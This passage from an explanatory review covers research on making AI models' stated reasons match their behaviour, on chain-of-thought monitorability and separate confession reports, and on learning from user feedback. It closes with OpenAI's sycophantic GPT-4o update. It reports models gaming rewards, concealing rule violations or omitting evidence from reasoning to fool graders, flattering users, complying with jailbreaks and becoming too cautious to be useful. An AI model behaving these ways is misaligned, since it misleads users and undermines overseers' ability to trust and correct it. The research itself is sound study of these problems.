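The method worked well for hints. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87 per cent of the answers that a hint had changed, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. When Hase and Potts only described the test to Qwen3-235B in the prompt, its score on a measure that combines detections and false alarms rose by 11 points, compared with 36 points from training. Rewriting failed reasoning also worked better than reinforcement learning that only sampled and scored it. Rewriting took two hours to reach a score that took the other method more than ten, and it didn't make the reasoning longer.

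Training helped much less with hints against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marks one option as incorrect. It raised the combined score for these hints only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer.

The gains also nearly disappeared when a language model wrote more varied edits, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance, with the simulator's accuracy rising by about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from answers that were easier to predict, not from better reasoning, and accuracy didn't improve on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. One likely cause is that the policy can't predict which feature an edit will change. In a separate experiment, the researchers put the hint only in the edited question, so the policy had to guess which hint to discuss.

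This is a serious limit for uses like diagnosis. A developer who suspects that a patient's sex affects the answer can build edits that change it, but the method helps much less with influences that nobody has thought of. Training on hints didn't improve results on the varied edits either.

A policy can also exploit the reward by following hints more often and saying so. Its reasoning usually helps the simulator most when a hint has changed the answer, because the simulator rarely guesses this by itself. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 could make the policy follow hints more, while lower weights could make it follow them less. They chose 5 because it kept the influence of hints roughly constant in large models.

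### Changing the report or changing the behaviour

A reason and an answer that don't match can be brought into line from either side. The policy in the donut example could say that it follows the user's opinion, or it could stop following it and answer "Yes" both times. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat both as self-consistency, and argue that developers should train for it directly. Standard training scores each output separately, so it can't detect a fault that shows only when someone compares two outputs. They propose maximising

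ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency

where consistency is 0 if a set of outputs fits together and −1 if it doesn't, and λ sets how much this counts. For stated reasons, the outputs fit together if the reasoning explains the difference between the answers to the original and the edited question.

The ordinary objective is necessary because consistent answers can still be wrong. A policy that answered "No" to both versions of the donut question would be consistent. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful, and that enforcing consistency could do harm where an answer should depend on context. Another objection is that someone still has to specify which outputs should agree. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing consistent answers.

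They offer an argument and a common notation for earlier methods but no new experiment, and the evidence they cite is mixed. In one study, consistency training made some deliberately flawed models more sycophantic. Turpin and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the model they had trained to ignore hints stayed consistent only until a reward favoured the opposite behaviour.

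### Testing a reason by editing the output

Reward models give scores without reasons, so a separate model has to supply the explanation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one in *RewardExplainer*. It reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes features that might explain why one scored higher. Another model then tests each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The researchers use direct preference optimisation to train the explainer to favour features that passed over those that didn't.

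In one pair, both answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 are wrong, since v is −1. The reward model gave 4.8 to a worked solution that ended in v = 24 and 2.4 to a bare "v = 4". The explainer's proposed reason was that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6. The proposed reason therefore passed the test, and it showed that the reward model had scored the answers on a poor basis.

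The table shows results for one reward model, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer. For the first column of figures, a judge used the stated reason to guess which answer had scored higher.

| Source of the reasons | Judge guesses correctly | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of qualities | 74% | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 46% | 44% | 36% |
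| Explainer, trained to imitate GPT-4o | 74% | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer, trained on the edits as well | 92% | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Training on the edits clearly helped, and it helped with all nine combinations of reward model and explainer that He and colleagues tried. Even the best explainer's reasons nearly always pointed to the right answer but failed at least one of their two edits more than half the time. A reason can describe a real difference between two outputs without being what affected the reward model's score. If edits raised or lowered scores at random, about a quarter of reasons would pass both.

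Edits can also change more than the feature under test. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed reason was that the better answer responds directly before giving context. The editing model tested this by adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also gave the answer a clear, correct statement that it had lacked. Moving the same statement later in the other answer tests order better, and doing so lowered the score by 1.3.

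He and colleagues used the reasons to repair the reward models. They looked for reasons that cited features unrelated to quality, such as padding or a more polished style. They then added those features to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answers. On a test of resistance to reward hacking, one reward model's score rose from 70.2 to 77.8 per cent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8, so only about 3 points of the gain came from targeting those features. For the other two reward models, the advantage over ordinary data was 2.5 and 0.4 points.

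An explainer of this kind learns by seeing which of its guesses pass a test, without needing special access to the reward model's workings. A model that explains its own answers might learn the same way, so passing the test wouldn't show that it had observed its own computation.

### Whether to grade reasoning text at all

Some researchers want feedback on a model's reasons because an answer reached for the wrong reasons is likely to fail later, as the sugar beet network's answers would have in a field. Others want developers to leave the chain of thought ungraded so that it stays informative. If the reward depends on that text, the model can earn it by writing what the grader scores highly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites Korbak and colleagues' view that developers are lucky to have monitorable reasoning and cannot count on it. It lists pressure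 from monitors among the threats to monitorability, along with reasoning text that accidentally reaches the grader.

The effect of penalising a wrong written step depends largely on whether the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. If a model can multiply two large numbers only by writing out the working, the penalty must change the calculation for the answer to become correct. A model that can reach its answer without the text may change only the text. Models can often act on bad reasons, such as a preference for one kind of patient, without writing them down, and people who favour grading explanations most want to correct these reasons.

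Training models to mention hints and rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour both fall between the two positions. Both methods change the reasoning text, but they score it against what the model did when the input changed, so a pleasant falsehood doesn't score well. This protection covers only the edits that developers test. In other cases, the model has still learned that graders read its reasoning.

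Leaving the text ungraded doesn't fully protect it either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that the same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on the answer can also change the reasoning. Its own experiments concern loss of monitorability when the reward is faulty.

### Grading a separate report

A compromise is to leave the chain of thought alone and grade an explanation that the model writes after its answer. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with what it calls confessions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate report, and the reward for honesty in the report doesn't depend on how well the model did the task.

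Suppose a policy uses the forbidden math book and gets the right answer. If a single score gives a point for the answer and takes one away for admitting the violation, the policy gets 1 if it conceals the violation and 0 if it admits it. With separate scores, the answer earns a point whether or not the policy admits the violation, and an honest report earns another.

*Split Personality Training* reports that few cases of misbehaviour went unconfessed. A model that confessed to everything would achieve the same result, so judging accuracy also requires counting false confessions, as it does for mentions of hints. In related work, researchers trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions, and the models also became more likely to admit to hidden harmful goals in adversarial tests.

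Both methods train the same parameters that produce the main answer, so training for honesty could make the model worse at its task. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training only a small set of additional parameters, which are used for the report and switched off while the model answers, so the main answers stay the same.

Even when the report is separated, the grader needs a way to check whether it is true. If the model may have broken a rule, such as by using the math book, a developer can rerun the problem without the book and compare the answers. For other claims, the chain of thought is often the most convenient evidence. But if the grader uses it to catch false reports, and the resulting reward also trains the reasoning, the model can get a higher reward by leaving the evidence out. To keep the reasoning informative, developers would have to apply the honesty reward only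 to the words of the report. Even then, the reward could have some effect on the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

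## What deployed systems and their users show

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a painkiller leaflet and gets the wrong dose may reply, "No, the leaflet says one tablet." That reply is a critique the developer did not have to request or pay for. Popular chatbots receive huge numbers of such replies. If models could learn from them, developers would have far more human critiques than they could buy.

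### What users write after a bad answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of them read 300 conversations and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 that remained, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all:

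| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something the answer should have included | 24 |
| Said the answer was wrong and gave information about the error | 18 |
| Said only that the answer was wrong | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

In fewer than a fifth of these messages, the user both rejected an answer and explained the error. A rephrased request is also informative, but a developer has to compare it with the original to work out the complaint.

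The amount of feedback found depends heavily on which conversations are studied and what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection in which people used GPT models for everyday tasks. They found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first answer didn't fully satisfy the user, but the user may have thought of the label only after seeing the plot.

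Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral, to find feedback in a million conversations, too many for people to read. In a test on conversations the researchers had labelled, Mixtral marked 134 passages as feedback, of which 58 were among the 101 real cases. They then ran it on the whole collection and obtained 173,859 examples, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one. If Mixtral was as accurate there as in the test, only about 75,000 of these are real, though the researchers found many of its mistakes debatable.

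### Turning replies into verdicts

The simplest way to use a user's reply is to record only whether the user liked the previous answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 78 per cent of the time. When they fine-tuned on the same number of randomly chosen answers, the figure was 75 per cent. Selecting answers that users had praised therefore added little to the improvement from fine-tuning on any chatbot answers.

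A later experiment gives much stronger evidence that replies can teach a model. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, had people play a game with an 8-billion-parameter model. Both saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the person had to describe three to five of them so that the model would select exactly those. During the games, people naturally wrote replies such as "good" or "deselect the last one". After each round of about 330 games, the researchers used the original version of the model to judge from these replies whether each selection had pleased the player. They then trained the playing model on the selections judged to have pleased the player.

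Over six rounds, the share of games the model completed rose from 31 to 82 per cent. The untrained model, brought back in the last round, completed only 33 per cent, so the rise was not due to players getting better at describing shapes.

Training on the rejected selections as well gave worse results. The players could have any of 582 combinations of shapes in mind, so learning that one was wrong revealed little about which was right. Players often said in their messages what was wrong, but the method discarded that information.

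Approval was also unusually reliable in the game because each player knew which shapes were right and could see at once whether the model had selected them. By contrast, a patient who thanks a chatbot for summarizing a leaflet may not know that the summary gives the wrong dose.

### Using the content of a complaint

Liu and colleagues tested whether a complaint's content helps in ordinary conversations. They collected requests where users had complained about the answer, then had GPT-4o mini answer each request twice, once given only the request and once also given the old answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on sets of 20,000 new answers, and GPT-4 scored the results on two sets of test questions. Each cell shows the score after training on answers written without the complaints, followed by the score after training on answers written with them.

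| Model and source of conversations | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Long, complex questions (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

The complaints helped with short questions in three of the four cases but hurt with long ones in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely.

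In a reply to this work, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that automated judges fail to notice. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers, such as reversing a condition or deleting a crucial detail. It also wrote three comments on each error. For summary A, these would be "That's wrong", "The dose is wrong" and "It should be one tablet, not two". Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, and a stronger model checked whether they had corrected the error:

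| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, told only to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

This comparison separates the value of a verdict from the value of a reason more cleanly than most of the training experiments do. For Qwen3-8B, the bare verdict added 10 points, naming the problem added another 6, and supplying the correction added another 15. Much of the benefit of a detailed complaint may therefore come from the correction it contains. But the model that had planted the errors also wrote the comments, so they were always accurate. The comparison also involved no training.

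With complaints from real conversations, the share of answers that dealt with the complaint rose from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less reliable because the checking model judged whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Its decisions also agreed poorly with a person's, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

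Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only with the help of feedback, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the corrected or uncorrected answer was better. It chose the corrected answer 55 per cent of the time for planted errors and 34 per cent for real complaints, and otherwise chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie. When it compared the original answers with corrupted ones that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96 per cent of the time. The judge could evidently recognise most of the planted errors, but often overlooked them when the two answers also differed in other ways, such as style.

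A judge also seems more likely to miss an error that it couldn't have fixed by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's answers, it chose the corrected answer 88 per cent of the time if it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72 per cent of the time if it had needed feedback. This is a serious problem when a machine judge is used to measure the value of human critiques, because critiques are most useful where the machine is weakest.

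The bias could explain why a reward model in the 2025 study preferred answers written without the complaint. It explains the lower scores on long questions less convincingly, because those came from trained models answering new requests, where there was no earlier complaint for the judge to overlook.

### Complaints that apply to one user

A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a model shouldn't conclude that everyone wants vegan pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which complaints should apply to everyone who makes the same request, and it judged that only 48 per cent should. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86 per cent.

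One message can also mix several kinds of feedback. A user might reply to a summary, "The dose should be one tablet. Can you make it simpler for my father? And what should I call my cat?" In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split such messages into parts and sort each by its relation to the original request. The dose is a correction that every good summary needs. Simpler wording is an optional refinement, since a summary could be good without it. The question about the cat gives no reason to change the summary.

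When Qwen3-8B sorted real users' feedback this way, 19 per cent of the parts were necessary corrections, 43 per cent were optional refinements and 38 per cent were unusable. Li and colleagues' method, SLIFT, uses the corrections to change the model's default answers through self-distillation. It uses the refinements to train a separate set of parameters, which takes the default answer as input and determines whether the request calls for a change. Like C3PO, SLIFT addresses the danger of overgeneralisation, but it does so for feedback that users did not phrase as rules.

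On a test with simulated users, SLIFT raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 49.8 to 53.2. Using both corrections and refinements to change the default answers raised it only to 51.1, and self-distillation from whole, unsorted messages lowered it to 48.7. Sorting the messages therefore helped, at least for this model.

Training on real users' feedback raised the model's score on one test of instruction following by about 4 points, but raised its win rate on new requests from the same source by only about 1 point. The smaller gain may be partly due to the quality of the feedback. An automated annotator judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. Simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97 per cent of tasks, and real feedback in 50 per cent. When the researchers compared similar kinds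 of task, the figures were 97 and 54 per cent. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a deployed model could learn.

### Who gives feedback

Most users never rate an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who regularly used an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6 per cent of turns. An automated analysis of their messages found signs of satisfaction or annoyance in about 8 per cent, with annoyance roughly seven times as common as satisfaction.

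Buttons can attract a larger share of favourable feedback than typed chat messages do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website that uses Claude to review research papers. Visitors voted on about 2.5 per cent of its comments, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. Complaints dominate the feedback typed into chats, possibly because a complaint may get the user a better answer, while praise gets them nothing.

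Low response rates distort ratings most when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and users are happy with 800 of them. If users rate 1 per cent of the answers they like and 10 per cent of those they don't, the developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Approval appears to be 29 per cent when it is really 80. In simulations, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) found that average ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when given good initial information about how likely each group was to respond. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not remove the bias.

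Even a perfectly representative rating would measure only what users think of an answer. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer using a model may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Some users also approve of answers because they are harmful. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some of the praise came from users who were jailbreaking the model, or getting it to do things it had been trained to refuse. Rewarding every praised answer would train the model to comply with jailbreaks.

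Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a subtler conflict between what users approve of and what benefits them. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe risks were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

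Some users later regretted such conversations, saying things like "it wasn't me" after sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. A rating given before they sent the message could not have reflected that regret. The people who rate conversations may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may truly want to defer to an AI system. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the private conversations.

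### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users' verdicts misleading a developer is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

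OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can favour flattery even when every signal it uses is of some use. Suppose an honest answer to a user's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up half of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.75 overall and the honest one 0.65. The flattering answer has the higher total whenever approval counts for more than a third.

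OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and the standard evaluations looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The model had been trained partly on thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the trial were weak evidence that it was good in any other way. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

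Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

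This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, which the company calls an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI withdrew all the changes at once. To find out how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have had to train the same model without them and compare the two.

The account doesn't settle whether written reasons would have revealed the problem, but users' reasons alone probably wouldn't have. Few people would write "I liked this because it flattered me", just as no shopper said she had chosen her stockings because they were on the right. Users would be more likely to call the answer supportive or insightful, and a reward model trained on such reasons could have favoured flattery even more strongly. Some comments, such as "It agreed that I should quit my job tomorrow", might have revealed the problem, but only if someone at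 OpenAI had read them and seen the danger.

Reasons from the expert testers would probably have been more useful. They had noticed that the model seemed off, but that impression was easy to overrule with favourable numbers. If a tester had written "It praises every plan I describe", OpenAI could have checked the claim by giving the model good and bad plans and counting how often it praised each kind.
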